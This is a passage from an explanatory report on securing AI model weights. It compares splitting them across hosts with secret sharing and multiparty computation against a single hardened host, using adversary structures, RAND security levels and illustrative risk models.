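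Large cloud providers are also harder to buy secretly. All five plausible American hosts are listed companies that have to publish their major shareholders, so an intelligence agency could not hide its purchase of one behind a Liechtenstein law firm. A small private host, or a data centre that rents space to one, would be much easier to buy secretly.

Cloud customers also watch their providers closely. The State Department noticed the 2023 theft of its emails before Microsoft did because it paid for detailed access logs. But outside scrutiny is better at catching intruders than managers who cooperate with a government, as Hagelin did. Lavabit and Apple resisted government demands, but nobody knows how many companies quietly agreed.

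Pooling shares would also be easier to hide than any of these operations, because it only has to succeed once. The owners of Crypto AG had to deceive more than 250 employees and keep designing new weaknesses for decades, and customers could take the machines apart. The Swiss government inspected the machines it bought and influenced their design, and the parliamentary committee believes the government never received a weak one from Crypto AG. A model owner can also inspect the hosts' MPC program, but that wouldn't reveal whether someone had copied a share.

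## Secret sharing designed for hosts that fall together

An owner that expects one attacker to reach several hosts can plan for it when distributing the shares. Ordinary threshold schemes limit how many hosts can be corrupt, regardless of which ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, defines the adversary as able to compromise up to t of n parties. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, point out that such assumptions treat all sets of the same size as equally likely to fail.

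Suppose any three of five hosts can recover the weights, and each host has a 5% chance of losing its share in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that three or more hosts lose their shares that year is about 0.12%. Now suppose three hosts answer to one government, which has a 5% chance of ordering them to hand over their shares. The chance of losing the weights is then at least 5%, more than 40 times as high, although each host's own risk is unchanged.

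### Listing the sets

In cryptography, an adversary structure is a list of the sets of hosts that one adversary might corrupt together. Every subset of a listed set also counts, so the owner only has to write down the sets that aren't contained in a larger one.

Take five hosts, A to E, and three worries:

- **{A, B, C}:** one government has authority over all three.
- **{C, D}:** one contractor maintains both.
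- **{A, E}:** both run firmware from the same supplier.

A threshold scheme with one share per host works badly in this case. If any three shares are enough, the government gets the weights. If four are required, the scheme has to withstand any three corrupt hosts out of five. The hosts then can't rely on an honest majority, so they need a dealer or heavier cryptography to multiply shared values.

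Saito, Nishizeki and Ito first presented their method in 1987 and published the journal version, *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret*, in 1993. The method works for any list that doesn't include the set of all hosts. The owner splits the weight into random-looking pieces that add up to it, one for each of the largest listed sets, and gives each piece to every host outside that piece's set.

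In the example, the owner splits each weight into s1 + s2 + s3. The table uses the earlier split of 37 into 12, 45 and 80, modulo 100.

| Piece | Value | Made for | Hosts that hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 12 | {A, B, C} | D, E |
| s2 | 45 | {C, D} | A, B, E |
| s3 | 80 | {A, E} | B, C, D |

A, B and C together hold the 45 and the 80 but not the 12. C and D lack the 45, and A and E lack the 80. Any group that has at least one member outside each listed set holds all three pieces and can recover the weight. D and E are one such group.

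### Multiplying without a dealer

The layout also lets the hosts multiply hidden numbers using only their own pieces. Suppose the hidden input is 4, which the hosts hold as 60 + 21 + 23 in the same pattern. Multiplying 12 + 45 + 80 by 60 + 21 + 23 gives nine smaller products, and for each of them some host has both numbers:

- **E** has the 12 and 45 of the weight and the 60 and 21 of the input. It adds 12 × 60, 12 × 21 and 45 × 60 and gets 3,672, or 72.
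- **B** has the 45 and 80, and the 21 and 23. It adds 45 × 21, 45 × 23 and 80 × 21 and gets 3,660, or 60.
- **D** has the 12 and 80, and the 60 and 23. It adds 80 × 23, 80 × 60 and 12 × 23 and gets 6,916, or 16.

The three results add up to 148, which gives 48, the same as 4 × 37. To continue, B, D and E each split their result into three new random pieces and send them out in the original pattern, and every host adds up what it receives. The pieces of the weights never leave the hosts.

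This scheme needs more storage than a simple split between two hosts. A and C hold one full-size piece each, and B, D and E hold two each, for a total of eight pieces. For a trillion weights at eight bytes each, that comes to 64 terabytes, compared with 16 for the simple split.

E holds both the 12 and the 45 because it is the only host outside both {A, B, C} and {C, D}. Likewise, D holds both the 12 and the 80, and B holds both the 45 and the 80. Two pieces share no host only if the two sets they were made for together include every host.

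### The covering conditions

Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer proved that this is a general limit. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Cramer, Damgård and Maurer, 1997) reports their result that hosts can compute any function securely against a passive adversary with unlimited computing power if and only if no two listed sets together cover all the hosts. Against a malicious adversary, the condition is that no three cover them. The familiar rules that fewer than half of the hosts may cheat passively, or fewer than a third maliciously, are special cases.

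The passive limit can be proved by imagining two people running the protocol. If two listed sets covered all the hosts, one person could play the hosts in the first set and the other could play the rest. They could then compute on their secrets without trusting each other, and the secrets would stay safe however much computing power either person had. Cryptographers have proved that two people can't do this even for a task as simple as finding out whether at least one of them holds a 1.

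Computational assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, relax the passive limit. Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues, in *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust*, collect the conditions:

| Corrupt hosts | Adversary with unlimited computing power | Adversary with limited computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | No two listed sets cover all hosts | No single listed set covers all hosts |
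| Malicious, and hosts can broadcast or sign messages | No two | No two |
| Malicious, without broadcast or signatures | No three | No three |

Malicious hosts can send different messages to different hosts. A broadcast channel prevents this by guaranteeing that everyone receives the same message, while signatures let a host prove what another one sent. Cramer and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to extend protocols for malicious hosts under computational assumptions from thresholds to general lists of which hosts might fall together. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* gives a protocol that doesn't need those assumptions but has an exponentially small chance of error.

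The five-host example meets the two-set condition but not the three-set condition, because {A, B, C}, {C, D} and {A, E} together cover all five hosts. If the hosts might cheat as well as pool their shares, they need to sign their messages, which is easy to arrange.

The malicious rows describe security strong enough that cheaters can't stop the honest hosts from getting the answer. An owner cares mostly about keeping the weights secret and may accept a run that stops when somebody cheats. Under computational assumptions, protocols with this weaker security exist even if only one host is honest.

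Every system with two hosts, A and B, already has to relax the passive limit, because the sets {A} and {B} together include every host. It therefore needs heavier cryptography or a dealer that neither host controls.

Cramer and colleagues point out that the two-set condition allows a scheme to withstand a corrupt majority, provided it doesn't have to withstand every majority. In the five-host example, the scheme withstands collusion by A, B and C. In the seven-holder design that Gong and colleagues built to identify colluders, holders 1, 4 and 5 can recover the secret, but holders 2, 3, 6 and 7 learn nothing even if they pool everything they have.

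### Cheaper layouts for the same list

A and C do none of the multiplying in the example. If the owner drops them, B, D and E each hold two of the three pieces, which is the ordinary scheme in which any two of three hosts can recover the weights. This scheme works here because no listed set contains two of B, D and E. An owner may therefore need the list only to choose hosts. Dropping A and C also removes two pairs, A with D and C with E, from which a thief could have recovered the weights.

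Another layout keeps all five hosts but gives some more shares than others. In Adi Shamir's 1979 threshold method, each share is one point on a curve, and enough points determine the curve. The owner could deal seven shares, any four of which recover the weight, giving two each to D and E and one to each of the others. The government, the contractor and the firmware supplier would then each get only three. This layout stores fewer pieces than the method of Saito and colleagues and protects against more sets of hosts, but it requires arithmetic modulo a prime, which suits accelerators less well than arithmetic modulo a power of two.

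| Layout | Pieces stored | Can A, B and C recover the weights? | Pairs that can | Hosts needed to multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five, one share each | 5 | Yes | None | All five |
| Three pieces matched to the list | 8 | No | AD, BD, BE, CE, DE | B, D, E |
| Only B, D and E, any two enough | 6 | No | BD, BE, DE | B, D, E |
| Seven shares, any four enough, D and E hold two | 7 | No | DE | All five |
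| All five shares needed | 5 | No | None | All five, plus a dealer or heavier cryptography |

Unequal shares also help when no suitable trio exists. Suppose an owner has one large cloud and three small hosts, and thinks any two of the small hosts could fall together. Every trio then contains two small hosts that might fall at once. The owner can create five shares, any three of which recover the weights, and give two to the cloud and one to each small host. Neither the cloud alone nor any two small hosts would then have enough shares to recover the weights.

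This shortcut doesn't work for some lists. In the seven-holder design, each trio that can recover would need more shares than each foursome that can't. That is impossible because every holder belongs to three of the seven trios and four of the seven foursomes, so the foursomes hold more shares on average. *Optimal Multiple Assignments Based on Integer Programming in Secret Sharing Schemes* (Ogawa, 2007) uses integer programming, a method for finding the best whole-number solution, to decide how to assign shares for general lists.

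With many hosts, the list of sets that might fall together can become very long. Hirt (2016), in *Compact Adversary Structures*, calls protocols for general lists "unreasonably inefficient" because the number of sets typically grows exponentially with the number of parties. If any seven of 15 hosts might fall together, the list has 6,435 largest sets, and the secret is split into as many pieces. He proposes a short language for describing lists that efficient protocols can handle. Hirt and Maurer's method, in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, has groups of hosts jointly imitate single players, but its protocols grow exponentially long for some lists.

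Agreeing on messages also adds communication overhead. According to *Multivalued Consensus* (2026), for some lists that meet the three-set condition, n hosts agreeing on a long message must send at least on the order of n^(1/3) times as much data as they would with a threshold protocol. For five hosts that factor is about 1.7, ignoring constants. Neither overhead matters much for frontier weights, since few companies could be hosts.

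### Sets that break the scheme

Suppose D buys E, so the owner has to add {D, E} to the list. The owner would make a fourth piece and give it to A, B and C. Each listed set would still lack a piece, so the stored weights would stay secret, and the hosts would store 11 pieces in total instead of eight. But {A, B, C} and {D, E} together include all five hosts. Only D and E hold the piece made for {A, B, C}, and only A, B and C hold the new one, so no host can multiply the two pieces.

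The hosts can still multiply if they use heavier cryptography or if the owner deals the random numbers. But then it is simpler to split each weight into five pieces and require all of them, since that takes five pieces instead of 11. With {A, B, C} and {D, E} both on the list, the owner also has to accept outages. If D and E go offline, A, B and C must not be able to continue, because a group that can run the model alone can also recover the weights.

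Now suppose one supplier could open all five hosts. The set {A, B, C, D, E} is then on the list, and no scheme can keep the weights from it, because all the hosts together must be able to use them. Computational assumptions don't help, since the adversary already has every piece. The owner has to change the hosts, or at least the supplier at one of them.

Adding a sixth host, F, with a different supplier only partly solves this. F might be corrupt too, so {F} belongs on the list, and {F} and the other five together cover all the hosts. The six hosts would therefore need a dealer or heavier cryptography, and only F would protect the weights from the supplier. If the owner trusted F enough to leave {F} off the list, the owner could just give F all the weights.

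Nvidia supplies accelerators to all five plausible American hosts, so this case isn't far-fetched. If one flaw, such as a planted backdoor, could expose every share before the owner next changes them, the owner has to list all five as hosts that could fall together.

### When the parties disagree about the list

So far one list has applied to everybody, but a customer and a model owner may fear different people. Damgård and colleagues let each party write its own list. They call an honest party foreseeing if its list includes the set the adversary actually corrupts, and naive if it doesn't. Their protocols protect foreseeing parties fully but may leave naive ones with little or no protection.

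Separate lists help in some cases with malicious parties. Suppose the first of three parties distrusts the second, the second distrusts the third, and the third distrusts the first. Separate lists let them compute securely without the broadcast channel that a single list would require.

Damgård and colleagues prove that, when corrupt parties are passive and only pool what they hold, separate lists give the parties no more capability than merging them into one. The merged list must therefore meet the covering condition, however much the parties disagree.

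In their secret-sharing protocol, secrecy depends only on the dealer's list. The owner's list therefore decides whether the weights stay secret, but the hosts also handle customers' prompts. An owner in San Francisco might leave {A, B, C} off its list because its government could order it to hand over the weights directly, and list {D, E} because they share a parent company. A customer in Paris who worries about American surveillance would list {A, B, C}. The merged list covers every host, so the hosts would need a dealer or heavier cryptography. The customer might not accept the owner as the dealer, because an owner colluding with one host could recover the prompts.

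Cachin and Tackmann apply the idea to systems whose members must agree on shared records. The members' lists are compatible only if, for any two members, one set from each of their lists and a third set that appears on both lists can never together include every member. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) notes that this limits how freely a member can choose its list.

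The XRP Ledger, a blockchain associated with Ripple, tried something similar. Each of its validators names other validators that it doesn't expect to conspire against it, and Ripple recommends a default list. According to Cachin and Tackmann, estimates of the necessary overlap between any two lists grew from 20% to more than 40% and then to 90%. The paper that arrived at 90% also gave a counterexample in which the system could get stuck if two validators' lists overlapped by less than 99%, so in effect all validators need the same list. Cachin and Tackmann wrote in 2019 that non-threshold assumptions shared by all members had "not actually been used in practice".

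*Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that turns any compatible collection of separate lists into one shared list. For tasks such as reaching agreement, the shared list works whenever the separate lists would have. Separate lists do better only for simpler tasks, such as one kind of broadcast. The paper names geographic location, operating system and administrative domain as typical reasons machines fail together, much like the causes behind the sets in the five-host example.

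### Who draws up the list, and what an omission costs

The owner can start with the people and companies who can reach each share. Anyone who can reach two or more hosts defines a set of hosts that could fall together. The owner then has to add governments, suppliers and parent companies, which rarely appear in any host's access records. No party can do this alone. The hosts know their contractors and the suppliers know their customers, but neither has a reason to tell the owner everything.

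Amores-Sesar and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that collects each participant's assumptions, checks that they are compatible and sends everyone the combined result. An auditor could do this for the hosts, comparing their contractors and suppliers without showing any host the others' records. But the auditor would become an attractive target, because it would know which firm an attacker could use to get into two hosts.

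Damgård and colleagues assume that the parties make their beliefs public and don't expect this to cause trouble, but it could for frontier weights. A published list of the hosts expected to fall together would tell a thief which contractor to bribe, and a government might object to being on it. Keeping the list secret wouldn't help much, because the layout of the pieces reveals it. The hosts need to know where to send each piece, and anyone who sees that only D and E hold s1 can work out that the owner expects A, B and C to fall together.

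If the adversary corrupts a set that isn't on the list, the security proofs guarantee nothing. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (2025) describes honest members whose assumptions miss the actual failures as having "wrong friends". In agreement systems where each member has its own list, such a mistake mainly hurts the member that made it, according to Amores-Sesar and colleagues, but with secret-shared weights, one mistake in the owner's list can expose the whole model.

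The damage depends on which set the owner missed and on the layout. With the eight-piece layout, it does no harm if the owner doesn't know that B and C have the same landlord, because both are already in {A, B, C}. But if B and D use the same sign-in service, one stolen administrator login opens both hosts, which together hold all three pieces.

Five of the ten pairs can recover the weights under that layout, while no pair can under an ordinary any-three-of-five scheme. By protecting against the government, the owner has therefore made itself more vulnerable to connections it doesn't know about. If each of the five pairs has an independent 1% yearly chance of falling together through such a connection, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% a year, about the same as the 5% risk from the government that the layout was meant to remove.

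The owner can reduce this risk by listing as many sets as the covering condition allows, including ones it has no reason to fear. The layout with seven shares already does this, since it protects against {A, B, C} and every pair except D and E, and adding any other set would break the condition. The owner then most needs to investigate the contractors, landlords and suppliers of D and E.

Requiring all five shares is safest if the owner doubts its list of which sets of hosts could fall together, because a set missing from the list matters only if it contains all five hosts. But the owner gives up efficient multiplication, and any one host can stop the model by going offline.

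## Two or more hosts compared with one well-defended host

No way of distributing the shares protects against an attacker who can break into every host. An owner who fears such an attacker could instead run the model at a single host and spend the money on guarding it. The owner would have to trust that host with the complete weights, but the host could use defences that MPC makes difficult.

### RAND's five security levels

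The usual measure of weight security comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of defence |
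|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords, access logs, updates | None required |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys | None required |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies, which staff reach only through a restricted program | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, enclaves | 4 |
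| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The main idea from SL3 upwards is to leave an attacker very few places to attack. Some of the experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

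They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others thought wouldn't work and would badly disrupt normal use. A limit looks workable for a host that only answers prompts. If it writes 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it needs to send out only 0.4 megabytes a second. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so copying them through a connection capped at that rate would take 58 days, even if the host sent no answers. A laboratory that serves many more tokens could apply a separate cap to each group of machines.

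IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank consulted 21 experts, also argues that weights are too big to memorise and that their size makes them harder to take out unnoticed. Splitting them can lose this advantage, because MPC requires a link between the hosts that can easily carry even full-length shares. The owner can cap traffic on every other connection, but not on this link. By the earlier estimate for PUMA's method, a trillion-parameter model would need about 300 gigabytes of traffic per token, so an 8-terabyte share is only as big as the traffic for 27 tokens.

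### What laboratories reach in 2026

Anthropic's current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to its August 2026 risk report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, they aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can stop these attackers yet. ASL-3 is close to RAND's SL3, although SL3 is also supposed to stop insiders.

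The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people for access to weights, and new logins every hour for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without showing which ones. The company expects protecting the weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. It also points out that blocking other ways of copying a model makes stealing the weights more attractive.

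In its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had mostly tested how much isolation would reduce productivity and had done less on physical security.

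In August 2026, OpenAI thought its coming model Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, so it announced isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A tool that finds flaws in widely used software would help an attacker break into one well-defended host, and it would be even more useful against two hosts that run the same software.

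Anthropic's policy recommends stronger security than the company has achieved. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that the policy recommends that the industry protect weights even against a company's chief executive, and that it names RAND's SL4.

### Proposals for the highest level

In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It suggested that laboratories would need new hardware and help from national security agencies.

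*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts an American government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres. The first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. It is meant to protect against states by 2028 or 2029. The Security Level 5 Task Force (2026), which published the standard, wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

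RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about timing. It says a specialised SL5 site could use existing technology. The site would run only finished models, behind data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Its operators would accept limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, not for ordinary customers. It proposes a detailed design and a prototype as the next step, so the claim still needs testing. IAPS's *After Mythos* also recommends a small pilot to find out what secure inference would cost.

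This kind of site would be a poor place to keep a share, because MPC needs a fast two-way connection, which would undo much of the isolation.

### A model for failures that strike every host

No laboratory publishes its chance of losing its weights in a given year, so any numerical comparison must use assumed inputs. The comparison can still show which inputs matter.

Engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. Two emergency pumps are much less useful if one fire can destroy both. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama checked for air leaks with a candle and set fire to cables that served several supposedly separate safety systems. The beta-factor model, from the same period, assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures affect all the units at once and that the rest are independent.

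If each host has a yearly chance q of losing its share, and recovering the weights takes both shares, the chance of a leak is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If q is 10% and β is 0.2, shared causes compromise both hosts in 2% of years. Each host also has an 8% chance per year of being compromised independently, so both are compromised that way in 0.64% of years (0.08 × 0.08). The total chance of both being compromised is about 2.6% per year, compared with 1% if the hosts were independent.

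The table varies β while keeping the risk per host at 10%.

| β | Two hosts, both shares needed | Three hosts, any two enough | Three hosts, all shares needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each percentage is also the level below which the owner must get a single host's risk for it to be safer than two hosts. At β = 0.2, the single host has to be about four times as safe as an ordinary one. At β = 0.5, it has to be twice as safe.

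With β at 0.2, adding hosts cannot bring the risk below 2%, because the shared causes compromise all of them. An owner with three hosts would do better to replace a supplier the hosts share than to add a fourth host.

Choosing β is guesswork. Safety engineers often use values from 1% to 10% for backup equipment, but those values are for accidental failures, and an attacker deliberately looks for a shared flaw. One way to choose β is to estimate how likely host B is to have been compromised if host A has. In the model, a β of 0.2 makes that probability about one in four. The earlier guess that a government which had corrupted one host would have a 50% chance of corrupting the other corresponds to a β of nearly 0.5.

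The model also underestimates the risk of the arrangement in which any two of three hosts are enough. The only shared causes it includes are those that compromise all three hosts, but a contractor who works for two of them could also take the weights. If each of the three pairs had its own 0.5% yearly chance of being compromised together in this way, the estimate would rise from 3.8% to about 5.2%.

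Shared causes of failure also weaken a single host's defences. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of the four layers RAND requires at SL4, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all four is 0.8%. If a tenth of the ways past one layer also get the attacker past the others, perhaps because the same administrator manages them all, the chance is 3.5%. An owner who counts layers without checking who controls them will overestimate the security of one strong host, just as counting servers leads to overestimating the security of several weak ones.

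### Adding the owner's own copy

If the owner's complete copy has a 5% chance of leaking each year, splitting the running model can't bring the total below 5%.

| Arrangement for the running model | Its own risk | With a 5% risk at the owner |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary host | 10% | 14.5% |
| One hardened host | 3% | 7.9% |
| Two hosts, both shares needed, β = 0.2 | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Three hosts, all shares needed, β = 0.2 | 2.1% | 6.9% |

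The gap between one hardened host and two ordinary ones is less than half a percentage point, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. Cutting the owner's own risk from 5% to 4% would lower the overall risk by about one percentage point, more than adding the third host does.

Owners also need to protect their own copies better. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though they would probably cut back on this. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that checkpoints, which are saved during training so that it can resume after a fault, are also portable copies of the model, and that existing data-centre standards don't cover them well enough. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes exploiting extra, less secure copies.

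The single hardened host also has to be the only host with a complete copy of the weights. A laboratory that sells its model through three clouds has a complete copy running on each. Even if each of these copies has a 3% risk of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 8.7%, or about 13% counting the owner's copy.

Two hosts have the same problem if the owner splits the model for a few sensitive jobs and serves everyone else from a complete copy. An owner would probably do this at today's MPC speeds. The split copy would then add its 2.6% to the other risks, for a total of about 10.3%.

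### What the percentages leave out

The calculation adds up the risks as if somebody tried every route. An attacker with the time and money for only one would pick the easiest, which in the example is the owner's network, where the risk is 5%. Whether the model runs at one hardened host or two ordinary ones would not affect that attacker's chances until the owner had brought its own risk below about 3%.

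A stolen share remains useful to a thief until the owner changes the shares. The chance that two hosts both lose their shares within three years is about 10.5% if the owner never changes them and about 7.7% if the owner changes them every year. One host with a 3% yearly risk has an 8.7% chance of leaking the weights over the same period, so two hosts lose their advantage if the owner never changes the shares.

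If each host is offline 0.1% of the time and a fifth of those outages affect every host at once, one host would be down for about 9 hours a year. A system that needs both of its two hosts would be down for about 16 hours, and one that needs any two of its three hosts would be down for under 2 hours. The three-host system would also have a higher chance of a leak, 3.8% instead of 2.6%.

MPC slows a model a thousandfold or more, while enclaves on accelerators slow it by a few percent. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that enclaves are the only practical way to protect language models in use today, although they lack the formal guarantees of cryptography. MPC's slowness also adds security work, because handling the same load takes a thousand times as many machines, all of which need guarding.

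Two hosts have to share a security budget. Suppose each $50 million halves a host's risk of a breach, starting from 10%, and β stays at 0.2. With $100 million, a single host's risk falls to 2.5%, while the risk that both of two equally funded hosts are breached is 1.2%. With $300 million, the figures are 0.16% for the single host and 0.26% for the pair. On these assumptions, splitting the weights is safer on a modest budget and using one host is safer on a very large one. Nobody knows whether spending reduces risk this steadily, and the SL5 plans suggest that time and suitable hardware are tighter constraints than money.

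### Which attackers each design stops

A single β averages over attackers that differ widely. This table divides the 10% risk per host among four attackers. The numbers are again invented, but they give an average β of 0.2.

| Attacker | Yearly risk at one host | β | Two hosts, both shares needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider acting alone | 4% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Criminal group or rival | 3% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
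| Foreign state's hackers | 2% | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Government with authority over the hosts | 1% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Total | 10% | 0.2 | 2.2% |

The total is below the earlier 2.6% because the simple model also counts years in which, say, an insider takes A's share and a criminal group takes B's, even though the two would still have to find each other to combine the shares.

Splitting the weights between hosts helps most against a lone insider. It cuts the risk from one about twelvefold, because only someone like a shared contractor can reach both hosts. A single hardened host can get some of the same benefit by requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. The split is probably stronger, because those two people work for the same company and may be friends, but the approval rule barely affects speed. A hardened host can also get some of the benefit of splitting against criminals,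 who usually look for an easy way in and would struggle to get terabytes past a bandwidth limit.

The best argument for two hosts is that the host company might be the thief. A single host could defeat its own enclaves cheaply, whereas two independent companies would have to collude to steal the weights. The owner can avoid this risk without MPC by running the model in its own data centre, since it already has the weights. Anthropic's roadmap refers to the company's "own datacenter buildout," so this option is realistic for at least one large laboratory. It does give the owner another building to guard.

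The single host looks better against a foreign state's hackers if it can reach SL4. State hackers can obtain several previously unknown flaws, and if two ordinary hosts use the same accelerators and server software, there is a good chance that one flaw will work against both. RAND's approach at SL4 is to stop trusting general-purpose hardware and software at the critical points, which is much easier to do at one site than at two companies. Two hosts with different suppliers would reduce the single host's advantage.

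When a government can order a host to hand over weights, the host's location matters more than its defences. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that companies will find it much harder to protect weights from a state willing to use its power at home. Splitting the weights into shares held in two countries therefore protects them better than one strong host when the order comes from a foreign government, but neither design protects a laboratory from its own government.

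### Combining the two

A developer could also harden both hosts and split the weights between them. Suppose hardening removes nine-tenths of the risk from insiders and criminals and half the risk from foreign hackers, but does not reduce the risk from government orders. One hardened host would then have a 2.7% risk, and two would have about 1.2%. Splitting the weights cuts the risk by a little over a factor of two in this case, compared with more than four for ordinary hosts. The benefit is smaller because hardening mainly removes the risk from attackers who strike one host at a time, so a larger share of the remaining risk is common to both. A thousandfold slowdown would be hard to justify for this reduction, except for short and very sensitive jobs.

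Splitting the decryption key instead of the weights would be much cheaper, because the model would run at nearly full speed without MPC. In a design published by NVIDIA, the model's developer sends encrypted weights to a customer's machines, which decrypt them only inside enclaves. The owner could divide the key between itself and an outside organisation, and each would release its part only after checking the enclave's attestation. Starting the model or reading a stolen disk would then require both parts. Once the model was running, though, the complete weights would sit in one host's memory, where anyone who could defeat the enclave could read them.

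Secret sharing may be most useful for the owner's own copies. The owner doesn't have to compute on a backup or an old checkpoint, so MPC's overhead doesn't apply. The shares also don't need the large modulus that MPC uses, so each can be the same size as the weights, about 2 terabytes for a trillion parameters. The owner could keep one share in its own vault and another with a separate organisation, and combine them only in an isolated room. The owner would need a spare of each share, because losing either would destroy that copy.

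This can't remove all of the owner's 5% risk, because researchers who work with the current model every day would still need a complete copy. But if it cut that risk to 3%, the total risk with one hardened host would fall from 7.9% to 5.9%. That reduction is five times as large as the one from replacing the hardened host with two ordinary hosts running MPC.
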